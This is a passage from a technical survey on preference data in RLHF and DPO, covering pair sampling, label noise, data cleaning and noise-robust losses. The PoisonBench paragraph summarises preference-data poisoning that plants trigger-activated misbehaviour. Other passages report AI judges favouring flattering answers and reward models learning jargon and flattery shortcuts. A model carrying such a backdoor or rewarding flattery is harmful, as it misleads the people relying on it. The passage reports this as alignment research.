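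Best-of-$K$ sampling increases both the curvature and the gradient bound when the policy is far from the target. With $K = 8$ and a distant target, the paper's formula gives about 1.7 times the curvature of ordinary sampling. Close to the target, it gives about half, because the best draw then lies near the policy's current guess and the pair provides less information. Best-of-$K$ sampling also lowers the gradient bound near the target if the baseline for ordinary sampling is 1.13, the value the paper's formula gives for $K = 1$. The paper reports a higher bound there because it uses a baseline of 0.56.

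In this model, better sampling speeds up the work within a round but doesn't reduce the number of rounds. If each round trains to completion and then resets the reference model, the remaining distance to the target after $t$ rounds is

$$\frac{\beta}{\beta + 2t\sigma_0^2}$$

of the original distance, where $\sigma_0$ is the policy's initial standard deviation. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\sigma_0^2 = 0.05$, half the distance remains after one round and a tenth after nine. The formula contains nothing about the quality of the data, provided they cover every response.

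Kim and colleagues also trained Tülu 3 8B, replacing UltraFeedback's chosen responses with the highest-scoring samples from the model. The resulting policy won 52.7% of comparisons against ordinary DPO. After a second round, with samples from the new policy, the win rate was 58.6% against ordinary DPO and 52.1% against the first-round policy. These are final win rates rather than training curves, and the second-round policy also had more training, so they don't show that better samples made learning faster.

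### Choosing pairs for faster convergence

Shi, Zhou and Du (2024) prove in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization* that the choice of response pairs can change the rate at which online DPO converges. They assume a tabular policy, rewards between 0 and 1, and exact gradients. After $T$ steps, the largest error in the implicit reward difference between any two responses is at most $0.588^T$ if both responses in each training pair are drawn uniformly, and at most $0.611^{2^T-1}$ with their mixed sampler.

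| Gradient steps | Error limit, uniform | Error limit, mixed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.588 | 0.611 |
| 3 | 0.203 | 0.032 |
| 5 | 0.070 | 0.0000002 |

They also prove that uniform sampling can't match this faster rate in an example with three responses.

The difference comes from the logistic function. DPO corrects errors in predicted probabilities, but the aim is to correct errors in rewards. The logistic curve flattens as the reward gap widens, so the same reward error produces a weaker correction on a pair with a large gap than on a pair with a small one. The mixed sampler compensates by drawing pairs with large gaps more often. It draws a pair with a gap of 1, the largest possible here, only 1.27 times as often as a pair with no gap. With the right learning rate, the main part of the error then cancels at every step.

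That cancellation depends on exact gradients. When the gradients are noisy, Shi and colleagues prove only that the mixed sampler quickly reduces the error to a level set by the noise. They have no matching lower bound for uniform sampling, so it is unproven that the mixed sampler converges faster in the noisy case.

They also adapted the sampler to language models and trained for three rounds, using one gold reward model for both the labels and the win rates. The table gives win rates against the reference model on test prompts. Ordinary DPO takes its pairs from the reference model, while on-policy DPO takes them from the latest policy.

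| Method | Safe-RLHF, round 2 | Safe-RLHF, round 3 | Iterative-Prompt, round 2 | Iterative-Prompt, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 70.4 | 73.3 | 71.2 | 79.0 |
| On-policy DPO | 71.0 | 78.3 | 77.5 | 83.5 |
| One response from each model | 70.2 | 78.7 | 80.3 | 82.1 |
| Mixed sampler | 71.9 | 80.7 | 77.7 | 84.4 |

By the third round, switching to fresh responses had added about five points on each dataset. The mixed sampler added another 2.4 points on Safe-RLHF and 0.9 on Iterative-Prompt, but the 0.9-point gain is smaller than the variation between runs. The fastest method also depends on when training stops. On Iterative-Prompt, taking one response from each model was ahead after two rounds but behind after three.

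*PILAF* (Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) derives a similar sampler from how much information each label provides. This information is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the first response wins, and grows with the difference between the two responses' gradients. The value of $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ and about 0.05 at $p = 0.95$. A label is therefore most informative when the two responses are equally good but differ in content. Near-identical responses provide little information because their gradients are almost the same. The formula applies to a model that is already close to the right answer, has plenty of data and receives labels that follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, so it does not necessarily contradict the evidence that models learn more from pairs in which one response is clearly better.

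When training Llama-3.1-8B, their sampler reached the other methods' final reward about halfway through the second round of DPO. By their count, this saved about 40% of the training and labels, although generating each pair took 1.5 times as much compute as ordinary sampling. When they instead collected new labels at every step, ordinary sampling eventually reached almost the same reward, but with a KL divergence of 21.5, compared with 15.4 for their sampler. In both tests, the reward model Skywork-Reward provided both the labels and the scores.

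### Combining old pairs with new ones

Developers often have a large dataset of old pairs and a small budget for new labels. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment*, prove that using both can require fewer labels than either alone. (Their method differs from HyPO, which adds unlabelled samples to DPO.) They assume that rewards depend linearly on $d$ known features. With $T$ new labels, the gap to the best policy is at most of order

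$$\sqrt{\frac{d\,d_{\text{hyb}}}{T}}$$

where $d_{\text{hyb}}$ is the number of directions in feature space that the old data cover poorly. For purely offline or purely online learning, no method can guarantee better than order $\sqrt{d^2/T}$ in the worst case. If the old pairs leave only 10 of 100 directions uncovered, the hybrid method needs about a tenth as many new labels for the same accuracy. The old responses needn't be good ones, since even poor responses can show how a feature affects preferences.

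These rates omit constants, and the hybrid bound contains a factor of $e^{2R}$, where $R$ is the largest possible reward. At $R = 5$, that factor is about 22,000, so the bound can't predict how many labels a real project would save. In a simulation with 500 possible responses and 500 old pairs, the hybrid method outperformed the offline and online alternatives with the same total number of pairs. Bose and colleagues did not test it on a language model.

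The Gemma experiment provides measured curves at a more realistic scale, though without a separate stock of old pairs. Asghari and colleagues compared offline RLHF with three alternatives. One collected pairs from the latest policy every 25,600 labels and retrained from scratch. Another updated after every 64 labels. The third did the same but chose which pairs to label. The policy generated 16 responses to each prompt, and 100 small networks attached to the reward model predicted the winner of every possible pair. The pair on which their predictions varied most went to the simulated labeller. For a question about a sentence's sentiment, "positive" against "Neutral" was an informative pair, but "Positive." against "Positive sentiment." was not.

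All three alternatives did much better than offline RLHF for the same number of labels, and choosing pairs by uncertainty did best. But besides using different data, the continuous methods trained the policy on eight ordered pairs per label, compared with two for offline RLHF. They also needed a small positive constant in every policy update, without which online training improved for a while and then collapsed. The paper's headline figure, a 1,000-fold saving in labels, is an extrapolation that compares the new method on a million labels with offline RLHF on a billion, 5,000 times as many as in the largest run.

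Sampling only from the current policy can also make it stop producing promising kinds of response before they have been sampled often enough. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, 2026) addresses this by using past comparisons to give a bonus to responses whose quality is still uncertain. The paper reports better sample efficiency than strong baselines and gives a theoretical bound that is tighter for easier tasks.

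## Does better data improve behaviour on unfamiliar prompts?

Better labels probably help on unfamiliar prompts, but the evidence is limited and comes mostly from reward models. In one experiment, replacing half the training labels with random ones lowered a reward model's accuracy by almost nine points on one outside benchmark and by 2.5 points on another. At the same error rate, errors that all favour one feature, such as length, can do more harm than random ones, because a model can apply that preference to any prompt. No published experiment seems to have varied only label quality and then judged a policy's answers in a domain or language deliberately excluded from its training data.

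### Three tests of generalisation

Suppose a developer trains a model on pairs of short replies to nervous speakers. The easiest test uses new pairs of short replies to other nervous speakers. A second test uses a new domain, such as summarising a news article or helping with a letter in French. A third keeps the nervous speakers but uses responses unlike any in the training data, such as a ten-page plan. Earlier sections covered accuracy on held-out pairs and DPO's trouble with unseen responses, so this section is mainly about new domains.

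*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes prompt shift from response shift, but in practice tests of the two overlap because a new kind of prompt nearly always brings new kinds of response. For example, a good summary of a news article reads differently from a good summary of a Reddit post.

### RLHF as the prompts become less familiar

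*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta et al., 2023) compared supervised fine-tuning, RLHF with PPO, and best-of-16 sampling from the fine-tuned model. All the models were based on LLaMA 7B, and GPT-4 compared their answers with reference answers. The summarisation models were trained on Reddit posts and tested on both Reddit posts and news articles. The instruction-following models came from AlpacaFarm, and their harder tests were AlpacaEval and a new set of multi-step instructions.

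RLHF beat supervised fine-tuning on every test set, but its lead didn't always grow as the prompts became less familiar. All three methods did worse on news articles than on Reddit posts, by similar amounts. The drops on AlpacaEval were also similar, although RLHF gained about 3.5 points in direct comparisons with the fine-tuned model. The multi-step instructions were the only test where RLHF's performance clearly dropped less than fine-tuning's.

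The reward model for summaries transferred well from Reddit to news. It ranked 75.8% of the Reddit pairs and 71.6% of the news pairs correctly, and people also agree less about the news pairs. Kirk and colleagues infer that best-of-16 did worse on news because the fine-tuned model generated weaker candidates, not because the reward model ranked them poorly.

RLHF also made the summaries less diverse. In samples of 16 summaries for each of 500 inputs, the RLHF model's summaries differed much less in wording and meaning than the fine-tuned model's. A stronger KL penalty lowered both quality and diversity. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) later recovered some of the loss by changing the training method, raising diversity on Reddit summaries by an average of 18% and 14% for two small Llama models.

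Kirk and colleagues varied the training method but not the quality of the labels, so their results don't show what better preference data would do. The methods also used different training data. AlpacaFarm's fine-tuned model was trained to imitate answers from an OpenAI model, while RLHF added human comparisons of the fine-tuned model's own answers. RLHF's advantage could therefore come from the algorithm, the comparisons or the larger amount of data.

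Later work suggests that prompt variety explains part of the difference between reinforcement learning and fine-tuning. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) found that fine-tuning matched or beat reinforcement learning on decision-making benchmarks with the right training data. Models trained with one fixed prompt came to depend on its surface form, and training with more varied prompts removed that dependence. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) proves that, in a simplified setting, fine-tuning generalises to new problems if the methods those problems require appear often enough in the training data. Both papers study training on example answers, so it is only a reasonable guess that varied prompts would help preference training in the same way.

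### DPO's implicit reward in a new domain

Lin and colleagues (not the team that studied wide and uniform gaps) tested whether a separate reward model generalises better than the implicit reward that DPO learns from the same pairs. They trained both on HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena or UltraFeedback, using three models of 2 to 7 billion parameters, and tested each on five other datasets. The separate reward model was more accurate in 52% of the experiments on new pairs from the training dataset and in over 90% of those on the other datasets. The implicit reward's accuracy dropped by 3% on average and by 7% at most.

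This carried over to the policy. After the researchers used each kind of reward to label new pairs for two more rounds of DPO, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was 13.9% with the separate reward model and 11.1% with the implicit reward. The prompts in these rounds came from a different set than those used to train the reward model.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, found that the result depends on the kind of shift. (Razin also led the studies on likelihood displacement and reward variance.) They trained both kinds of reward on either UltraFeedback or RewardMATH, a set of mathematics preference pairs. The table shows accuracy averaged over six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

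| Training data | Test pairs | Separate reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | New UltraFeedback pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | The same, reworded or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | New RewardMATH pairs | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics from RewardBench | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

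The separate reward model did better than the implicit reward when responses expressed similar content in different words. Razin and colleagues explain that the implicit reward depends more on the exact words in a response, whereas a separate reward model can use the language model's internal representation of its meaning. But the implicit reward did better when both were trained on chat data and tested on mathematics and code, and they don't establish why. Lin and colleagues tested on chat, web questions and summaries, so the two papers don't necessarily conflict.

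The bottom row is the most relevant to data quality. Both kinds of reward ranked mathematics pairs almost perfectly, so the training labels were consistent enough to learn from, but both were barely better than guessing outside mathematics. Consistent labels in a narrow domain are therefore not enough to produce a reward model that works elsewhere.

### Experiments that change only the labels

Comparing HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and UltraFeedback can't isolate the effect of label quality, because the datasets differ in their prompts, responses, labellers and size. Any of these differences could explain why a model trained on one dataset transfers better. The comparison of five datasets by Ivison and colleagues has the same limitation. There is also little evidence on how the choice of labellers affects transfer. Ouyang and colleagues tested reward models on the judgements of people outside the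 training group, but this doesn't show whether preferences carry over to new kinds of prompt.

A cleaner design keeps the same pairs and corrupts some of the labels. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond Binary Preferences* with HelpSteer2, whose labels run from −3 (the second response is much better) through 0 (a tie) to 3. They replaced a share of the labels with random draws from the seven levels, trained a reward model from Llama-3.1-8B, and tested it on two benchmarks from other sources.

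A random draw gives the wrong winner only three times in seven, so the second column of the table converts the share replaced into the share of clear preferences reversed.

| Labels replaced | Preferences reversed | RewardBench, average | RewardBench, safety | RM-Bench, average | RM-Bench, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 84.3 | 89.7 | 65.4 | 55.8 |
| 25% | 11% | 80.4 | 88.5 | 65.5 | 55.6 |
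| 50% | 21% | 75.7 | 87.8 | 62.9 | 55.7 |
| 75% | 32% | 72.2 | 74.3 | 59.7 | 53.1 |
| 100% | 43% | 53.2 | 48.0 | 45.2 | 48.5 |

Replacing half of the labels with random ones lowered the RewardBench average by almost nine points but the RM-Bench average by only 2.5. Accuracy on safety pairs held up until three quarters of the labels were random. Afsharrad and colleagues suggest this is because safety preferences give a clearer signal. Accuracy on mathematics pairs also changed little, but the reward model ranked just 55.8% of them correctly even with the original labels, so it had little accuracy to lose.

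Results for single categories may be unreliable, because the paper reports only one figure for each condition. On RewardBench's reasoning pairs, for example, the model trained entirely on random labels scored 66.8%, while the model with half of its labels intact scored 61.9%.

The averages roughly agree with those of Zhang, Jing and colleagues, whose reward models also lost accuracy on RewardBench after label flips. The size of the loss depended heavily on the training data. Both experiments isolate label errors as the cause, but neither trained a policy on the corrupted rewards and tested it in a new domain. The closest result for a policy is the fall in MT-Bench scores that Devanathan and colleagues found when they flipped UltraFeedback's labels. But MT-Bench, like UltraFeedback, consists of general requests to a chatbot, so the shift in prompts is mild at most.

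Labels that record the strength of a preference may also transfer better. An ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model trained on HelpSteer2 pairs without preference strength made 433 errors on RewardBench, while one trained on the same pairs with it made 282. The loss function also changed, so the extra information may not explain the whole improvement.

### How a labelling habit spreads to every prompt

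Suppose labellers often choose the longer or more confident of two answers. A model can then predict many labels from length or tone alone, which researchers call shortcut learning. Such a shortcut transfers easily to unfamiliar prompts because every response has a length and a tone, whether the prompt asks for a recipe, a poem or tax advice. A mistaken label about one tax rule should have little effect on how the model handles poems.

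Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, measured several shortcuts. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from Skywork's preference data, when only one response was structured (with a list, for example), it was chosen 65.5% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that corresponds to a score advantage of about 0.64.

If two responses are otherwise equal, a reward model that has learned this small preference for structure (65.5%) will always score the structured one higher. When $\beta$ is low, RLHF amplifies even a small score gap. At $\beta = 0.1$, a policy that used lists in one answer out of ten would end up using them in more than 98% of answers, on every kind of prompt where the reward model applied this preference.

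To see what models had learned, Bharadwaj and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite answers to 100 queries for each feature, so that the two versions of each answer differed mainly in that feature. They tested four reward models trained on the Skywork data and three commercial language models acting as judges. The structured version won 89.5% of the time.

The reward models' preference for structured responses was mostly harmless because people liked them too, and the models disagreed with the majority of human judges on only about 15% of these pairs. When answers were vague or full of jargon, they disagreed more than half the time. The training data had favoured jargon only slightly, with the jargon-laden response chosen in 54.4% of the pairs where the other had none. Across all five features (length, structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness), models and people disagreed on 39.4% of pairs. The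 features correlated weakly and negatively with people's choices (−0.12 on average), but positively with a reward model's choices (0.36).

These correlations don't prove that the labels caused the bias, since the underlying language models may already have been biased this way. In a further experiment, the researchers trained reward models on extra pairs that marked the exaggerated version as rejected. Disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, while accuracy on RewardBench stayed about the same. This is some causal evidence that the data can weaken a shortcut, though most of the disagreement remained.

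AI labels can introduce shortcuts of their own. The commercial models preferred the flattering answer in roughly 75–85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people. A developer who used them as labellers would get consistent labels that favour flattery on many different prompts.

### Random and systematic errors at the same rate

Random errors partly cancel out over many pairs, whereas errors in the same direction add up. Suppose labellers choose the longer response in half of the pairs, so length doesn't predict quality. Flipping 10% of the labels at random leaves that share at half. If all the flips fall on pairs where the longer response had won, the shorter response now wins 60% of the time, and length helps predict the label. With 40% of the labels flipped this way, the shorter response wins 90% of the time.

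Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), a different team from the one behind *PLC-DPO*, compared the two kinds of error in *Learning Where It Matters*. They trained Pythia-2.8B with DPO on Anthropic's HH data, flipping labels either at random or to favour shorter answers. The table shows how often the policy's implicit reward ranked test pairs correctly.

| Labels flipped | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
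| At random | 63.3 | 62.3 | 62.9 | 58.5 | 57.0 |
| According to length | 63.3 | 51.7 | 54.3 | 54.3 | 52.0 |

With 10% of the labels flipped, random errors lowered accuracy by one point, while length-based errors lowered it by almost twelve, to near chance. Adding more length-based flips did not lower it further, which is odd and may reflect variation between runs. The test pairs came from the same dataset as the training pairs, so the experiment shows how strongly a model can learn a shortcut but not how far that shortcut affects its behaviour on unfamiliar prompts.

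The best evidence that a pattern in the labels spreads to unfamiliar prompts comes from experiments that corrupt the data deliberately. *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested 22 models in eight scenarios where an attacker had added harmful examples to the preference data. The effect grew log-linearly with the share of harmful examples. If this means that the effect rises with the logarithm of the share, going from 1% to 2% adds as much as going from 10% to 20%, so even a small share matters. By contrast, randomly flipping 1% of the labels would remove only 2% of the average training signal.

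Some of the attacks taught a model to misbehave when a certain trigger appeared in the prompt. Fu and colleagues found that the behaviour also appeared with triggers that weren't in the poisoned data, and that larger models weren't always more resistant. Attackers choose examples to do as much damage as possible, so ordinary labelling habits probably have weaker effects.

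## Is it better to clean the data or to change the loss?

In the broadest comparison, removing suspect pairs helped more than switching to a loss designed for noisy labels, but the cleaning relied on six strong reward models. With 40% of labels flipped, the lead of noise-resistant losses over DPO ranges from nothing to more than 20 points, depending on the study. Newer methods estimate how likely each label is to be wrong, but unless some labels are known to be correct, these methods rely on assumptions that can't be confirmed from the data.

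### Keep, flip or remove

Suppose a share $q$ of the labels that a filter flags is wrong. Early in DPO training, the average push toward the better response on these pairs is proportional to $1-2q$ if the developer keeps the labels, $2q-1$ if they flip them, and zero if they remove the pairs. Flipping therefore helps only if more than half of the flagged labels are wrong. Removal loses some signal but can't train the model toward the worse response, and it also discards pairs whose prompt or responses are bad.

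In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 cleaning methods on four datasets in a benchmark called PrefCleanBench. Some methods use GPT-4o to score both responses, some use reward models, and others apply simple rules, such as keeping the 6,000 prompts that cover the most topics and tasks. For each version of the data, they fine-tuned Llama3-8B on the chosen responses and then trained it with DPO. A reward model not used in the cleaning scored the trained model's answers. The table shows the average score for some of the methods.

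| Cleaning method | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| GPT-4o disagrees: remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| GPT-4o disagrees: flip | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Most of six reward models disagree: remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Most of six reward models disagree: flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| All six reward models disagree: remove | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
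| Keep only complex prompts | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |

Only one of the 13 methods raised the score on every dataset. It removed the pairs on which at least four of the six reward models contradicted the label. Flipping those labels also worked on HH-RLHF, much as reversing suspect labels did in *Secrets of RLHF*, but it halved the score on PKU-SafeRLHF. Yeh and Li tried both removal and flipping with five ways of flagging pairs on four datasets, and removal gave the higher score in 16 of the 20 comparisons.

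To find out why, they read 50 of the flagged pairs from HelpSteer2. Many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions without product data. Such pairs are of little use whichever response is marked as preferred. Some of the flagged labels were correct, so flipping them introduced errors.

On PKU-SafeRLHF, removing the pairs that all six models contradict cut the score to 3.27, while removing the pairs that most of them contradict raised it to 8.48. This is hard to explain by label quality, because the second group includes the first. The benchmark gives one score per condition, so variation between runs may partly explain the difference.

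Cleaning also changed the data for the fine-tuning stage before DPO. Removing a pair removes its chosen response from the examples the model imitates, and flipping a pair makes the model imitate the response that the annotator rejected. The scores therefore combine the effects of better comparisons for DPO and better examples for fine-tuning.

### Cleaning with reward models and scoring with one

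If reward models choose the data and another reward model scores the result, biases the models share can raise the score without improving the result. Excluding the scoring model from data selection reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because reward models are often trained on similar data.

As a second check, GPT-4o compared answers to 200 prompts from models trained on the cleaned and the original data. It favoured majority removal, with win-tie rates of 65–77%. These rates count ties as successes, so two equally good models would each have a win-tie rate of 65% if 30% of comparisons were ties. On UltraFeedback, all 13 methods had a win-tie rate of at least 58%, although ten of them lowered the reward score.

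GPT-4o also judged the results, so its own cleaning is a useful test of whether the evaluation was circular. Removing the pairs whose labels it disagreed with gave win-tie rates of only 49% on HH-RLHF and 47% on HelpSteer2, so using the same model to clean and judge was evidently not enough to produce a good result. Yeh and Li also compared GPT-4o's verdicts with human ones on 50 HH-RLHF prompts and found significant agreement. However, they couldn't measure how many of the removed labels were wrong, because they had no correct labels to check against.

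They attribute the majority vote's advantage over GPT-4o partly to pairs in which both responses are harmful. They expect six models to split on these pairs and the vote to remove them, whereas a single judge forced to choose keeps about half. But if the six models voted at random, at least four would contradict the label and remove the pair only 34% of the time, so the vote would keep more of these pairs than a single judge would. A simpler explanation is that the six models' individual mistakes partly cancel.

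Majority removal raised the reward score of all four other base models on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, but lowered it for two of them on UltraFeedback and three on HelpSteer2. The latter two datasets are reputed to be cleaner, and HelpSteer2's makers had already filtered it heavily, so there may have been less to gain.

The best share of data to remove also varies. Yeh and Li put it at 20–30%, close to the estimated noise rate of HH-RLHF. But when they removed the pairs with the smallest reward gaps from UltraFeedback, the reward score fell whether they removed 10%, 40% or any share they tried in between.

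Cleaning can also draw on several datasets. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2026) compared five open DPO datasets, including UltraFeedback and HelpSteer. It labelled each example by task and prompt quality, and used a reward model to check the order of the responses. A selection from all five, called UltraMix, is 30% smaller than the best single dataset and outperformed it on key benchmarks. The selection changed the mix of tasks as well as the share of wrong labels, so the gain can't be attributed to fewer wrong labels alone.

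### A loss that cancels random flips

If labels flip at random at a known rate $\epsilon$, a developer can correct for this without finding out which ones are wrong. Write $L(m) = -\log\sigma(m)$ for the DPO loss at margin $m$. The aim is a new loss $\hat L$ whose average over flips equals the loss on the correct label, whichever response is better:

$$(1-\epsilon)\,\hat L(m) + \epsilon\,\hat L(-m) = L(m)$$

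$$\epsilon\,\hat L(m) + (1-\epsilon)\,\hat L(-m) = L(-m)$$

Solving these two equations gives the loss that Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, call robust DPO, or rDPO:

$$\hat L(m) = \frac{(1-\epsilon)\,L(m) - \epsilon\,L(-m)}{1-2\epsilon}$$

Take the pair of replies to the panicking speaker, with a margin of 0.5 in favour of the warm reply. The DPO loss is 0.474 if the label favours the warm reply and 0.974 if it favours the blunt one. At 20% noise, rDPO turns these into

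$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.474 - 0.2 \times 0.974}{0.6} \approx 0.307 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{0.8 \times 0.974 - 0.2 \times 0.474}{0.6} \approx 1.141$$

If the warm reply is truly better, the rDPO loss takes the first value 80% of the time and the second 20%, for an average of 0.474. This equals the loss on the correct label, so rDPO is unbiased. cDPO softens the labels instead, and its loss is biased.

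The rDPO loss has higher variance than the DPO loss. A flip changes the DPO loss on this pair by 0.5 but the rDPO loss by 0.83. In general, rDPO multiplies the variance by $1/(1-2\epsilon)^2$. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues show that, for simple policies with good coverage, the number of pairs needed to guarantee a given quality grows by the same factor, as in Im and Li's theory. rDPO restores the size of the margins but not the information lost to the flips.

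In their clearest experiment, GPT-2-large learned to continue film reviews in a positive tone, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. With 40% of the labels flipped, DPO reached an average reward of 0.88, cDPO 0.83 and rDPO 0.99, the same as DPO on clean labels. Applying the correction to a reward model raised PPO's result from 0.78 to 0.94. This was an easy case, because the researchers kept only pairs with a definite difference in sentiment.

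The true noise rate in Anthropic's helpful and harmless data is unknown, so assumed rates from 10% to 40% were tested. An assumed rate of 10% worked best, although most estimates of the dataset's noise are above 25%, so the best setting does not measure the actual noise. Higher settings may have done worse because they amplify random error.

### If the assumed rate is wrong

Suppose 70% of people prefer the warm reply and 10% of labels flip, so 66% of the recorded labels favour it. With an assumed rate $\hat\epsilon$, rDPO aims for a preference probability of

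$$\tfrac12 + \frac{0.66 - \tfrac12}{1-2\hat\epsilon}$$

With the correct rate of 10%, the formula gives a preference of 70%. Assuming a rate of 30% gives 90%, which overstates the preference. Assuming 40% gives 130%, which no policy can reach, so the margin grows without limit.

Even when the rate is right, the loss has no lower bound, because it can be written as $\hat L(m) = L(m) - \frac{\epsilon}{1-2\epsilon}\,m$. If each pair has only one label and the network is large enough to memorise the labels, training can keep lowering the loss by fitting every label more strongly, including the wrong ones.

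### Losses that discount contradictions

Other losses give little weight to pairs that the policy ranks firmly against the label. A symmetric loss is one for which $\ell(m) + \ell(-m)$ is always the same constant $K$. With random flips, its average is

$$(1-\epsilon)\,\ell(m) + \epsilon\,\ell(-m) = (1-2\epsilon)\,\ell(m) + \epsilon K$$

With some losses, such as the sigmoid loss $\ell(m) = \sigma(-m)$, label flips scale down the expected loss and add a constant, so the best policy is the same as with clean labels, and training doesn't require knowing the flip rate $\epsilon$. The ramp loss is similar but piecewise linear, and ROPO blends the sigmoid loss with DPO's.

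The drawback of symmetric losses is that a model trained with them can't learn how strong a preference is. If 55% of labels favour one response, the sigmoid loss is lowest when the margin is infinite, just as it is when all the labels agree.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, take another route with unbiased DPO (UDPO). Apart from a constant, their loss is

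$$-\log\big[(1-\epsilon)\,\sigma(m) + \epsilon\,\sigma(-m)\big]$$

The expression in brackets is the probability of the recorded label, allowing for flips. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues had considered and rejected this loss because its average differs from the clean loss. Its minimum is still in the right place if the flip rate is correct and the data are unlimited. "Unbiased" here describes the resulting model, whereas for rDPO it describes the loss.

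The next table compares how strongly each loss pushes towards the recorded label at an assumed noise rate of 20%. A negative weight means the update reduces the margin.

| Loss | Margin −3 | Margin 0 | Margin 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| cDPO | 0.75 | 0.30 | −0.15 |
| rDPO | 1.29 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| UDPO | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| Sigmoid | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

At a margin of −3, the gradient under rDPO is about ten times as large as under UDPO. UDPO's smaller gradient limits the damage when the label is wrong, but the policy also learns much more slowly when the label is right and the policy is mistaken.

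Wang and colleagues also prove that overestimating the noise rate is safe with UDPO, but they assume that every pair has one certainly correct answer. For a 70/30 split, UDPO has the same target as rDPO, so an assumed noise rate of 30% again gives a target of 90%. Unlike rDPO's loss, UDPO's has a lower bound, which makes an overestimate less destabilising.

### How much the robust losses gain

Nishimori and colleagues compared all of these losses except UDPO, which is newer, on data with flipped labels. They gave rDPO the true rate of added flips and used ROPO's loss without the full method's filtering and new responses. The table shows win rates against a reference response.

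| Loss | HH-RLHF, 0% | 20% | 40% | UltraFeedback, 0% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 84.5 | 81.8 | 79.6 | 60.3 | 58.3 | 55.5 |
| cDPO | 84.3 | 80.8 | 79.7 | 60.2 | 56.8 | 54.4 |
| rDPO | 84.4 | 81.6 | 79.7 | 60.4 | 58.1 | 55.2 |
| ROPO | 86.3 | 83.6 | 81.2 | 62.9 | 62.9 | 58.4 |
| Ramp | 85.5 | 85.1 | 79.7 | 61.2 | 62.1 | 59.5 |
| Sigmoid | 85.8 | 84.4 | 82.1 | 63.3 | 63.5 | 60.7 |

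With 40% of the labels deliberately flipped, the sigmoid loss had a win rate 2.5 points higher than DPO's on HH-RLHF and 5.2 points higher on UltraFeedback. About half of that lead was already there with no added flips. This could reflect errors in the original labels, or the sigmoid loss may suit these models better. rDPO did no better than DPO. The win rates are averages over ten random seeds for sampling responses, so they don't show how much the results would vary if the researchers repeated the training.

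The same team found much larger differences when they trained small networks to compare handwritten digits. With 20% of labels flipped, accuracy was 73.9% with the logistic loss that DPO uses and 85.6% with the sigmoid loss. These networks made 100 passes over the data, compared with one for the language models, so they had far more opportunity to memorise wrong labels. Robust losses may matter most when training makes many passes over the same data.

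Wang and colleagues report much larger gains for language models too. They trained Llama-3.2-3B and had GPT-5 compare its answers with those it gave before preference training. When 40% of the preference labels in HH-RLHF's helpfulness data were flipped, the win rate was 69.8% with DPO, 84.4% with rDPO and 85.6% with UDPO. Nishimori and colleagues had found no benefit from rDPO with a model of the same size and family.

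Nishimori and colleagues started from a finished chat model, fixed $\beta$ at 0.1 and gave rDPO the true flip rate, whereas Wang and colleagues started from a base model and searched for the best settings for each method. A robust loss has an extra setting to tune, so a search has more chances to find a good run. On Reddit TL;DR, rDPO led DPO by almost 14 points even without added flips (85.9% against 72.2%), which suggests that DPO was doing badly for reasons other than the injected noise.

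The correction can also help reward models. With 40% of the labels flipped on TL;DR, summaries that an ordinary reward model picked from 20 candidates won 69.1% of comparisons, while those picked by a reward model trained with the UDPO-style loss won 77.5%.

### Comparing the two approaches

PrefCleanBench allows a direct comparison, because Yeh and Li trained Llama3-8B with DPO and seven other losses on the data before and after majority removal. The table shows three of the eight losses.

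| Loss | Data | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Original | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| DPO | Cleaned | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| IPO | Original | 5.57 | 3.42 | 4.81 | 6.58 |
| IPO | Cleaned | 6.50 | 3.72 | 7.21 | 6.76 |
| rDPO | Original | 4.24 | 3.66 | 4.90 | 5.81 |
| rDPO | Cleaned | 5.39 | 3.79 | 6.04 | 6.16 |

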